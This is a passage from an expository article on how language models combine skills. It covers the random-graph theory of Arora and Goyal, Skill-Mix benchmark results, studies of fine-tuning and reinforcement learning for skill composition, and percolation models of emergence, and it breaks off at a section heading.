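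Arora and Goyal's own experiment has the same weakness, because recognising one digit in an image does not depend on recognising another. They made 1,000 composite images, each with a different handwritten digit image in every quadrant, and labelled each composite with just one of its four digits, chosen at random. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of a pretrained vision model. The classifier's four most likely labels matched the digits in new images with about 92% accuracy. It learned more than the labels directly showed because it could not tell which digit would supply the label, so its best strategy was to score all four equally.

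If all the skills of an m-tuple lie in one text-piece, the combination is genuine, but most of the random-graph argument becomes unnecessary. A text-piece with eight different skills contains 28 pairs, 70 sets of four and one set of eight. When the model fails on that text-piece, the failure counts against all of these sets and against each single skill, so the average failure rate is θ for single skills, pairs and sets of eight.

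Simple counting then gives stronger results than the corollary in the example above. When θ is 5%, at least 80% of pairs have a failure rate of at most 25%, while the table's limit is 31%. When θ is 1.25%, the limit for sets of eight is about 6%, while the table's is again 31%. The table's limits are looser because they apply to joined pieces, which fail more often than their parts.

Within a text-piece, combinations improve exactly as fast as single skills on average because of the way the theory counts failures. If text-pieces require eight skills and a model fails on 10% of them, it already succeeds at the average set of eight 90% of the time. Under the doubling rule, which Chen and Arora call the theory's main prediction, a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. This rule describes how a conservative guarantee grows with scale and does not imply that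 the smaller model is unable to combine eight skills.

*Skill-Mix* (2023), a follow-up paper by Arora, Goyal and four colleagues, points out that the theory "did not need to specify what it means to 'combine' skills". Arora and Goyal see this as an advantage, because earlier attempts to define composition had become highly technical. The drawback is that the theory cannot distinguish a task whose skills depend on each other from a list of separate tasks.

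### How much the theory proves

The theory's claim about new combinations comes mainly from two assumptions, the scaling law and the cloze assumption. If each text-piece draws eight skills at random from a pool of 10,000, almost every new text-piece requires a combination that wasn't in the model's training data. The scaling law describes performance on new text, and the cloze assumption links low loss on that text to correct answers. Together, these assumptions imply that a good enough model gets most new combinations right. The proof works out how failures can be distributed among skills and m-tuples.

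The argument therefore depends on whether real text mixes skills so freely. If text kept reusing a small set of combinations, a model could reach the same loss by learning only those, and the falling loss would not be evidence that it could form new ones. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that if a model really can combine any four of a thousand skills, it must be generalizing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was convinced that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot, but the reason he gave was the text it produced in tests.

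Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only text from the same distribution as the training text, so it does not extend to puzzles designed to be unlike ordinary writing. Arora and Goyal also concede that a model may never learn many combinations and may misapply the ones it has learned. Their cloze questions test understanding, and they leave text generation to future work.

The theorem also requires far more text-pieces than skills. When the "skills" are 8-tuples, this means far more than 10^32 joined pieces. Arora and Goyal avoid the problem by defining the test text as arbitrarily large, so the guarantee describes an ideal distribution rather than any actual collection of text. This is mathematically valid, but it makes the guarantee hard to check. In a test set of a billion passages with eight skills each, nearly all combinations of eight skills would be missing and very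 few would occur twice, so nobody could measure the failure rate on a typical combination.

The weighting by frequency applies to m-tuples too, so the guarantee may cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. If 10,000 skills followed Zipf's law exactly, fewer than one in a million of the possible 8-tuples could account for 80% of the total weight, and the guarantee might hold only for these. They would still form something like 10^20 different sets of eight skills, far more than the training text contains. The argument about unseen combinations therefore still holds, but the claim about most combinations does not hold if all combinations are counted equally.

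The theory also doesn't predict whether a model will learn a particular combination before or after its parts. Liu and colleagues built composite tasks whose components depend on each other, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. Those three all involved finding the first letter of a word. Liu and colleagues object that both this theory and the quantization model leave open what the building blocks are and how they combine in practice.

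*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) finds a similar problem across the field. Theoretical studies use inconsistent methods and reach conflicting conclusions about whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can generalize to new combinations. In experiments, a model may also do well on a supposedly new combination because it has memorised the test material.

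## Can models combine skills they have rarely or never seen together?

A model that has learned to combine skills should succeed at combinations absent from its training text. These are hard to identify because nobody can check a trillion words for every possible set of skills. In *Skill-Mix*, Dingli Yu and colleagues asked models for combinations so unlikely that many should be new. Later studies trained models directly on combinations of skills.

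### How Skill-Mix works

Yu and colleagues listed 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, spatial reasoning, self-serving bias and red herring (bringing up something irrelevant to distract from a question). Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so any large model's training data covers it. They left out skills that turn up in almost any text, because a model could show those by accident. The topics, such as sewing, dueling and beekeeping, are fairly rare in print. They published only ten of the skills and ten of the topics, to discourage developers from training for the test.

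Each question combines m random skills with one random topic. For m = 5, there are 79 million sets of skills and 7.9 billion possible questions. The prompt includes the name, definition and an example of each skill. The model has to write a sensible text on the topic that uses all m skills in at most m − 1 sentences. It then gets a chance to improve its answer.

One question required three sentences about dueling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (applying a rule that holds for most cases to a single case). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as the fall of an object. He infers that he is nimble because most duelists of his reputation are, and says that only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 used four sentences, but corrected the length when asked to check. The researchers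 also took the four-skill test and needed more than seven minutes per question.

A grading model gives one point for each skill and one each for topic, sense and length. The main score is the share of questions with full marks. Each model writes three texts per question, and only the best one counts.

Yu and colleagues also made a stricter version of the test. They removed 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of samples from RedPajama, an open collection of training text with 1.2 trillion tokens, and gave no credit for a skill if the model's text mentioned it by name. Each cell in the table shows the score on the original version, then the score on the stricter one, both graded by GPT-4. All the models date from 2023.

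| Model | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% / 95% | 68% / 66% | 52% / 48% | 36% / 12% | 29% / 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% / 40% | 20% / 4% | 8% / 0% | 4% / 0% | not tested |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42% / 38% | 22% / 6% | 9% / 0% | 8% / 0% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% / 22% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% / 6% | 5% / 0% | 2% / 0% | not tested | not tested |
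| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | not tested | not tested |

### What the scores mean for the theory

Skill-Mix tests whether a model can use skills together, not just whether it can use each one reliably. GPT-4 scored 94% with two skills (m = 2). If skills succeeded or failed independently, that score would mean each worked about 97% of the time, and six would all work about 83% of the time. GPT-4 scored 29% with six. Fitting six skills into five sentences is harder than showing them one after another.

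The theory predicts that models with lower loss can combine more skills, and the three LLaMA-2 models offer a rough test because they share their training data. According to the Chinchilla formula, the 70-billion-parameter model has about 30% less excess entropy than the 7-billion one, so the theory's guarantee would extend to about 1.4 times as many skills. Yu and colleagues found that scores collapse at m = 2 skills for the smallest model and m = 3 for the other two. This fits the prediction, but whole numbers of skills are too coarse a measure to confirm it. At m = 3, the 13-billion model scored 5% and the 70-billion one 2%, but that lead disappeared when naming a skill no longer earned credit.

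Xwin-LM-70B's score is harder to explain by loss. The model has the same pretrained base as LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, but it scored 22% at m = 3, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 2%. It output "ChatGPT" when asked its name, which suggests that its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) with answers from OpenAI's models.

Arora and Goyal's theory also implies that models become competent at frequent skills sooner, so removing those skills from the test should make it harder. GPT-4's results partly support this. With the ban on naming skills already in place, removing the 17 common skills lowered its score at m = 5 from 24% to 12%, but its scores at m = 2, 3 and 4 rose slightly.

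The scores depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave its own texts full marks on 47% of questions at m = 3, while GPT-4 gave the same texts full marks on 2%. GPT-4 graded its own texts too, but favouritism can't explain its lead, because LLaMA-2 also ranked it first for every m above 2. Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's texts, and they disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average. They were less likely than the grading models to award the point for making sense, which the models gave more than 90% of the time.

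A more basic problem is that the theory concerns understanding text, while Skill-Mix asks a model to write. A writer can choose a situation in which the skills fit together easily. A reader also has to work out which skills a text requires, whereas the Skill-Mix prompt lists them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found in its experiments that success depended on recognising that a task was a combination and matching the right skill to each step. Skill-Mix scores therefore neither establish the kind of competence that the theory describes nor refute the theory.

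### Were GPT-4's combinations new?

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 must have produced some combinations that its training text did not contain. Suppose a short passage shows a given skill with probability p and is about a given topic with probability t, and the training text contains L sentences, each of which can begin a passage. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that show m given skills on a given topic is

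p^m × t × L.

OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so Yu and colleagues used RedPajama as a stand-in. They had GPT-4 check thousands of random three-sentence passages for skills and topics. After removing the common skills, they estimated that p is at most 0.0144, t is at most 0.0022 and L is at most 50 billion.

| m | Expected passages per combination | GPT-4's score | Share of successes that must be new |
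|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.068 | 12% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | 99% |

For m = 5, at most 6.8% of the possible questions have an example in the corpus. Even if GPT-4 answered all of these correctly by copying, they would account for at most 6.8 percentage points of its 12% success rate. Yu and colleagues make the more cautious claim that over a third of its correct answers were new. The other models scored zero at m = 5 or had already failed with fewer skills, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

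The result for five skills depends heavily on the size of the corpus. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) repeated the estimate for 2 trillion tokens in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* and got 11% instead of 6.8%, barely below GPT-4's score. They note that GPT-4 may have trained on more tokens. Beyond about 2.1 trillion tokens, the argument gives no guarantee for five skills. The limit for six skills is about 98 trillion.

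The expected number of passages also depends on their length. Yu and colleagues measured frequencies in passages of three sentences, but an answer with five skills can have four sentences and an answer with six can have five. If the chance of finding a skill or topic grows in proportion to length, the expected number rises to 0.38 for five skills, far above GPT-4's 12%, and to 0.035 for six, still below its 8%.

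The argument also depends on skills occurring independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Suppose a tenth of all text, such as essays and debates, uses every skill three times as often as the average. Pairs of skills would occur together only 1.4 times as often as they would if they were independent, but sets of six would occur together 73 times as often. The expected number of passages for six skills would rise from 0.001 to 0.07, almost as high as GPT-4's score.

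The scores rest on few successes. GPT-4 answered 100 questions for each m, and about 32% of random six-skill sets contain none of the 17 common skills. If Yu and colleagues calculated the stricter scores by discarding questions that contained a common skill, as their description suggests, the 8% represents only two or three successful texts.

The claim about five skills is therefore weak. The claim about six still holds if the corpus is ten times larger, the passages are longer, or skills cluster, but not if any two of these are true together.

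Much of the novelty also comes from the topic. Without it, the same estimates give up to 31 passages for each set of five skills and 0.45 for each set of six, so the argument can't show that GPT-4 combined a new set of skills. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a skill. *Skill Neologisms* restricts Arora and Goyal's skills to procedures, excluding facts, but Arora and Goyal also count knowledge in their example about the city councilmen. If knowledge of beekeeping is a skill, then applying five other skills to beekeeping combines six skills.

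The theory predicted success on unseen combinations of skills, but not any particular score. GPT-4's six-skill texts are therefore evidence for the theory if they were new.

### Learning to combine from a few thousand examples

Zhao and colleagues asked whether small models that do poorly on Skill-Mix could learn from examples. They used the 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and held out the other 48, from categories such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's thoughts, for testing. They also divided the topics in half.

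GPT-4 then wrote texts with one, two or three skills, and Zhao and colleagues kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The one-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the texts with two or three skills used only the training skills, so the training data included the held-out skills individually but never in combination.

The next table gives results on held-out skills and topics, again as the share of questions with full marks. The scoring gave no credit for named skills.

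| Model and fine-tuning | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One-skill texts only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| One-skill texts only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Texts with one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training on the one-skill texts raised LLaMA-2's score on single held-out skills from 46% to 87% but hardly helped it with sets of three. Most of its improvement on sets of three therefore came from practice at combining skills. This practice also helped it combine skills that the examples had never combined, and handle sets of four and five, although no example had more than three skills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills.

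Because GPT-4 might favour texts that resembled its own, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was used to regrade the LLaMA-2 results on the full list of skills. Claude gave higher scores than GPT-4, but both graders' scores showed an improvement. At m = 3, the score rose from 7% to 57% under Claude's grading and from 2% to 33% under GPT-4's.

It is less clear that the models learned to combine skills in general. They may have learned only how to fit several devices into a few sentences, which is what Skill-Mix rewards. Before this experiment, both models had been trained on trillions of words or a large part of the web, including many passages that required more than three skills, so the examples may have brought out an ability they already had.

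In either case, the experiment goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which does not cover fine-tuning or combinations of more skills than a text-piece requires. The experiment also shows that brief training on a narrow kind of text can raise a Skill-Mix score ninefold, so the score is a poor indicator of what a model learned from pretraining alone.

Another finding resembles the theory's prediction that models learn skills better from complex text. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on either about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each or a mixed set of 8,000, about 2,000 of which had three. On the full list of skills, the model scored 1% at m = 4 after training on the larger set and 11% after training on the smaller one. The prediction assumes equal loss on both kinds of text, which they did not measure in this experiment.

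Researchers have since used lists of skills to write general training data. One such method, Instruct-SkillMix, produced the random-pair examples that Wei, Du and colleagues compared with their own. Training on these random pairs lowered the WildBench score of the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B from 45.4 to 39.6, while training on examples based on related skills left it about level, at 45.7. Wei, Du and colleagues also varied the number of skills per example. Adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones raised a model's WildBench score from −23 to 24, a much larger effect than going from two skills to more. A language model graded these tests too.

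### Training on parts or on whole tasks

Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and training strengthens those that reach the right answer. The tasks usually have a single correct result that a program can check, which avoids the problem of relying on a model to grade answers. The skills also depend on one another, because each step uses the result of an earlier one.

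Models trained on skills separately often fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each. In almost all cases, they still failed on problems that needed both.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training a model on parts of tasks with training it on whole tasks. A part might be inserting one number into a list, and the whole task a series of insertions and deletions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. Training on whole tasks improved performance on both parts and whole tasks, while training on parts did little for whole tasks. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results had to be merged. On these tasks, the model trained on parts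 made almost no mistakes on single steps, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to nearly zero.

Accumulating errors explain some of this. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake 40% of the time. Long tasks also lead to intermediate results that rarely come up in single-step practice.

Models trained on small combinations of skills can improve on larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing maths problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. They learned to handle more numbers than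 they had practised with and to use solution structures that were new to them, but they remained weak on some deeply nested calculations.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, reports that models acquire new skills by composing ones they already have. *Select and Improve* (2026), in contrast, found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. One possible reason is that a model gets no reward to learn from if it never solves a combined problem.

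The best evidence of novel combinations comes from an artificial setting. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a small model learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained, so they didn't have to estimate how often skills appeared in it, as the argument about GPT-4 does. However, the task is much simpler than natural language.

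These results are compatible with the random-graph theory but do not test it. The theory is about text that always requires several skills at once, so the failures after separate practice do not contradict it.

### How well do newer models combine skills?

Skill-Mix tasks require a few sentences of text. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, including Arora, 2026) introduces Skill²-Bench, a test with longer tasks. It covers 558 skills in nine domains, including maths, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps, with neighbouring steps drawn from different domains and later steps depending on earlier answers. For example, a model may have to derive a number and then use it to plan a schedule.

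He, Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on these mixed tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that use only one skill. The table shows averages over five domains with checkable answers.

| Model | One skill | Mixed skills | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 |
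| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 |

All twelve models did worse on mixed tasks, by about 4 to 13 points. The three strongest lost relatively little overall but more in planning, where GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 58% to 45%, though it did not fall in coding. These figures are from August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

Models most often failed by continuing to use the skill from the previous step. After a geometry calculation, for instance, a model gave a short numerical answer to a step that required a long piece of creative writing. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step. Skill-Mix could not reveal this problem, because its prompt names the skills.

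The test also measures how hard it is to switch between two skills. This measure, called skill entropy, is unrelated to the excess entropy in prediction loss. It is the average accuracy on the two skills separately divided by the accuracy when one follows the other, after adding 0.1 to both figures. For a model that scores 80% on each skill alone and 60% on the pair, it is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Models generally scored lower on tasks with higher skill entropy. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 72% on the easiest third of tasks and 69% on the hardest. This drop is partly built in because Claude's own accuracy determined which switches counted as hard, but most of the other models followed the same pattern. Claude also graded the open-ended steps.

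The random-graph theory does not predict these drops. Its guarantee weights skill combinations by how often they occur, and a geometry proof followed by a short story is probably rare in any kind of text. A model could therefore do badly on that combination without contradicting the theorem.

He, Yang and colleagues then used the skill labels for training. Their model had to name the skill for each step before answering. Correct answers made up 70% of its reward, and the other 30% depended on whether the switches between its chosen skills were about as hard as those in the intended sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 68.4% on the whole benchmark, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 70.0%. The training tasks came from the same process as the test tasks, so this does not make the small model as capable as Claude in general. Training on the same tasks without the reward for skills raised the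 score to 58.8%, which is about seven-tenths of the improvement, and the labels accounted for the rest.

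## When do graph models predict a sharp threshold?

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement and does not explain how a model learns a skill. Later graph models add an explanation, and some predict that a little more training data can greatly change what a model can do.

### Texts that teach one skill at a time

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, by Liao, Chang and Hong, describes an idealised learner that can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text requires. People sometimes learn words this way, by working out the one unfamiliar word in a sentence.

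Suppose there are four skills, A to D, and four texts. The first text requires only A, the second A and B, the third B, C and D, and the fourth C and D. The learner gets A from the first text. Only B is now new in the second text, so it learns B. It can't learn C or D, because the third and fourth texts each require two new skills. With a fifth text requiring B and C, it would learn C, and then D from the third text. That one extra text would double the number of skills learned, from two to four.

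Engineers use the same procedure to repair damaged messages with low-density parity-check codes. Each check in the code covers several symbols, and when only one is missing, the decoder can work it out from the others. Filling it in may leave another check with only one symbol missing. Liao and colleagues take their mathematics from the theory of these codes.

In a large random graph, the result depends on the average number of skills per text, K, and the number of training texts per skill, R. (K was a fixed number in Arora and Goyal's theory, but here it varies from text to text.) Write u for the share of skills that the learner never learns, and p for the probability that a text containing a given skill cannot teach it. Then

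p = 1 − e^(−Ku) and u = e^(−KR(1−p)).

The first equation holds because a text contains, on average, Ku unlearned skills besides the given one, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−Ku). For the second, a skill occurs in KR texts on average. Of these, KR(1−p) can teach it, and the chance that there are none is e^(−KR(1−p)). Combining the two gives Liao and colleagues' fixed-point equation:

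p = 1 − e^(−K e^(−KR(1−p))).

One can solve the equation by starting with p = 1, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the new p, and repeating until p stops changing. Each round corresponds to another pass through the texts. The final p is also the share of new texts that the learner fails to understand, because understanding a text requires all of its skills.

The next table gives the solution for K = 3.

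| Texts per skill (R) | Skills learned | New texts understood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 93% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 96% |

With 10,000 skills, going from 10,000 to 11,000 texts raises the share of skills learned from 34% to 93%. Most of that increase occurs at R ≈ 1.04, where the share jumps from 46% to 90%. Liao and colleagues report thresholds of roughly 1, 1.5 and 2.5 texts per skill for K = 3, 4 and 5.

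The jump depends on both the learning rule and the texts. If a text could teach all its skills whatever the learner already knew, the share learned would be 1 − e^(−KR), which has no threshold. Even with the one-at-a-time rule, a true jump occurs only if K is above e (about 2.72). With two skills per text (K = 2), the share learned climbs steadily from 20% at R = 0.55 to 50% at 0.94 and 80% at 1.2. When there is a jump, it also appears in the share of skills learned, which counts each skill separately, so strict scoring is not the cause.

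The threshold depends on how capable the learner is. For a learner that can handle two new skills in one text, the threshold at K = 5 falls from about 2.5 texts per skill to a little over 0.5. Nobody knows which value applies to a language model.

More complex texts make learning harder in this model. The equation puts the threshold at about 18 texts per skill for K = 8 and about 13,000 for K = 16. A larger K strengthens the guarantee in Arora and Goyal's theorem, but that theorem assumes the failure rate that this model calculates. Even 13,000 texts per skill is small compared with real training data. If there were 10,000 equally common skills, Chinchilla's 14 billion passages would provide 1.4 million texts for each. According to this model, language models passed the threshold for common skills long ago, and any future jumps would involve much rarer ones.

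Liao and colleagues also consider several kinds of skills. When the same texts mix two kinds, both cross the threshold at the same time, because learning one kind lets the learner use texts that teach the other. When specialist skills require basic skills, there are two thresholds. In their example, a learner with fewer than about one basic text per basic skill learns almost nothing from specialist texts, however many it gets.

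They acknowledge large gaps between the model and real systems. It is unclear how a transformer learns a skill from a text, and the theory leaves out partly learned skills and the number of parameters. They have not tested the theory on a language model.

### The largest connected group of skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Nayak and Varshney, uses a similar learning process but adds a rule for combining skills. The model first learns concepts from texts, one at a time as above. It then gains skills at several levels from those concepts, and the more advanced skills also need prerequisites from the level below. Nayak and Varshney link two skills if the model has the prerequisites for both and if enough different pairs of the skills' concepts occur together in its training texts. In their numerical example, the required number of pairs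 rises from about one at the lowest level to about 1,100 at the highest.

They then assume that combining skills is transitive. If the training data contains enough examples of A with B and of B with C, the model can also combine A with C. It can therefore combine any two skills connected by a path of links. A composite skill is available when paths connect all its parts.

In a random network, links form only small clusters as long as skills have fewer than one link each on average. Above that level, one cluster contains a sizeable share of all skills, however large the network is. This cluster is the giant component, and its share γ satisfies

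γ = 1 − e^(−cγ),

where c is the average number of links per skill. A skill is outside the giant component only if none of its links lead there. It has cγ such links on average, so the chance of having none is e^(−cγ). If c is 1 or less, the only solution is γ = 0. If c is 2, the solution is about 0.8, since 1 − e^(−1.6) is 0.798.

The chance that m randomly chosen skills all lie in the giant component is γ^m. Nayak and Varshney use this as a lower bound on accuracy on a task that needs m skills.

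| Links per skill (c) | One skill (γ) | Two skills (γ²) | Five skills (γ⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

γ grows continuously from zero at c = 1, whereas the share of skills in the previous model jumps. The five-skill score is still only 0.3% when c is 20% above the threshold. The rise looks abrupt in Nayak and Varshney's plot because c changes quickly as computation increases. Their example has 1,000 skills at each level, so c rises from 1.2 to 3 when the share of linked pairs rises from 0.12% to 0.3%.

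The threshold comes mainly from how graph models define success. At c = 3, the training texts directly link only 0.3% of pairs, but the path rule counts 88% of all pairs as available. If only direct links counted, the share of available pairs would be proportional to c, with no threshold at c = 1.

### Plateaus and the Chinchilla rule

Each level of skills has its own threshold, so performance on a task that needs skills from only one level improves sharply at that threshold. If a task needs skills from several neighbouring levels, the thresholds fall at slightly different scales, so performance improves smoothly.

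Nayak and Varshney produce plateaus by putting the skills for a task into separate groups of levels. In their example, which has 100 levels, two-fifths of the task's demands are near level 20, two-fifths near level 60 and one-fifth near level 95. Accuracy then rises three times, with flat stretches in between. They conclude that a plateau may mean further gains are coming. But the curve would also be flat if the task had no harder levels left, and the theory has no way to measure the levels of a real task.

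The same model yields the Chinchilla rule, which is that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. Nayak and Varshney assume that the number of concepts a model has room for is proportional to its number of parameters. The computation needed for training is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget, more concepts means fewer texts. If the model is too small, it learns nearly all the concepts it has room for and could have held more. If it is too large, there are too few texts per concept, and learning stalls below the threshold. The best ratio of texts to concepts is therefore roughly constant, and a hundredfold budget should pay for ten times the parameters and ten times the data. (The exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula give a slightly different split, of about 8 and 12.5 times.)

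For their illustration, Nayak and Varshney choose 200,000 parameters per concept, 800,000 tokens per text and six concepts per text. Chinchilla would then have room for 350,000 concepts and would train on 1.75 million texts, or five per concept. This is just above the threshold for K = 6, which is about 4.5 texts per concept by Liao and colleagues' equation. The two numbers are close because of the chosen values, which are not realistic for individual texts. A text of 800,000 tokens is as long as several novels, whereas Arora and Goyal's text-pieces are at most a few pages long.

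### Does a path mean that a model can combine two skills?

Nayak and Varshney assert the path rule without testing it, but experiments on facts provide a partial test. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" form a path from Russ to Showing through Hay. They then asked the models in which city Russ's spouse was born.

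The training data had 693 such chains. For 450 of them, it also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to connect two facts. The other 243 were for testing. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

A model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the second is stored in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but the models still failed.

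The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite language. Whether a path in the graph was enough for a model to combine two facts therefore depended on how it had learned each link, which the graph does not represent.

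These failures don't show whether the same is true of skills, because the experiment tested facts instead of procedures, and the models learned most of those facts during a short period of fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can make models fail where ordinary training would not. In their tests on real facts, the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing seemed to narrow in larger models. However, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes earlier findings that the gap in combining known facts did not shrink with scale.

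Small models still have this gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about either step alone, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

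The path rule also needs much longer chains than these. In a random network of 1,000 skills with three links each, two connected skills are typically about six links apart. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained models on chains of two facts and found that the models had only limited success with chains of three. The models did well when the researchers split each longer chain into two shorter ones.

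On the other hand, a model may be able to combine skills without any path between them in its training examples. Zhao and colleagues' models improved at combinations absent from their fine-tuning data, although their pretraining text may have contained links between those skills. So counting paths could overestimate what a model can do in some cases and underestimate it in others.

### A threshold in an artificial language

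In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which following paths gives the right answer. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. For example, one class might contain people, who can be tall or stoic, and another telephones, which can ring. Every property is valid for every entity in its class, but the training sentences used only 15% of the valid pairs. To recognise the others, a model had to work out the classes.

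They trained a small transformer with two layers on 128 new sentences per step. It learned to write sentences, to put scrambled sentences in order and to build sentences from given words. Three changes stood out:

- The model began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps.
- After about 1,000 steps, as its grammar reached its peak, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences that needed only grammar and verbs.
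- After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy at matching properties to entities, which had been stuck at around 15%, began to climb towards 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs could have reached 20% at best at that stage.

They explain the third change by percolation, the process in which a network becomes connected as links are added. In their network, a link joins an entity and a property that have occurred together in a sentence. With E entities and K properties (here K is not the number of skills per text), a giant component should form after about √(EK) links. Once most of a class is connected, the model could infer that any entity in the class goes with any of its properties.

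For this language, the formula puts the threshold at √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,000 links. About a quarter of the sentences assign a property to an entity, so the model sees roughly 32 such pairs per step and would reach 4,000 after about 130 steps. The observed change came at around 10,000 steps, after the model had seen 320,000 examples of the 243,000 pairs in use. The formula's prediction is too early by a factor of almost 80, perhaps because a real model needs many examples before it uses a link.

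Lubana and colleagues use the formula only to predict how the threshold moves. Doubling the number of properties should delay it by a factor of √2. They varied the number from 14,800 to 38,800, which should cause a 1.6-fold delay, and the results for matching properties to entities were consistent with this. The number of properties did not affect when the model learned grammar or verbs, so the delay was specific to the part of the language they changed.

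The evidence for square-root scaling is still fairly weak. Lubana and colleagues judged it mostly by whether learning curves lined up after rescaling, over a range of less than threefold. For one measure, exponents between 0.5 and 1 looked plausible until they plotted it another way. The threshold for unscrambling sentences about properties instead grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, or nearly 2 with twice as many entities, and they have no explanation for this.

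The researchers used ordinary training in this experiment, so they did not build the threshold into the learning rule. Scoring does not explain the changes either, because the loss and scores with partial credit changed at similar points. The third change was a bend in the curve rather than a jump, as expected from a giant component that grows from zero. The design of the data did matter, because the classes never overlap and a path always leads to a valid pair. In ordinary language, classes overlap and a path can lead to an invalid pair. For example, "run" links noses to rivers, and rivers flood, but noses do not.

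### Looking for percolation in language models

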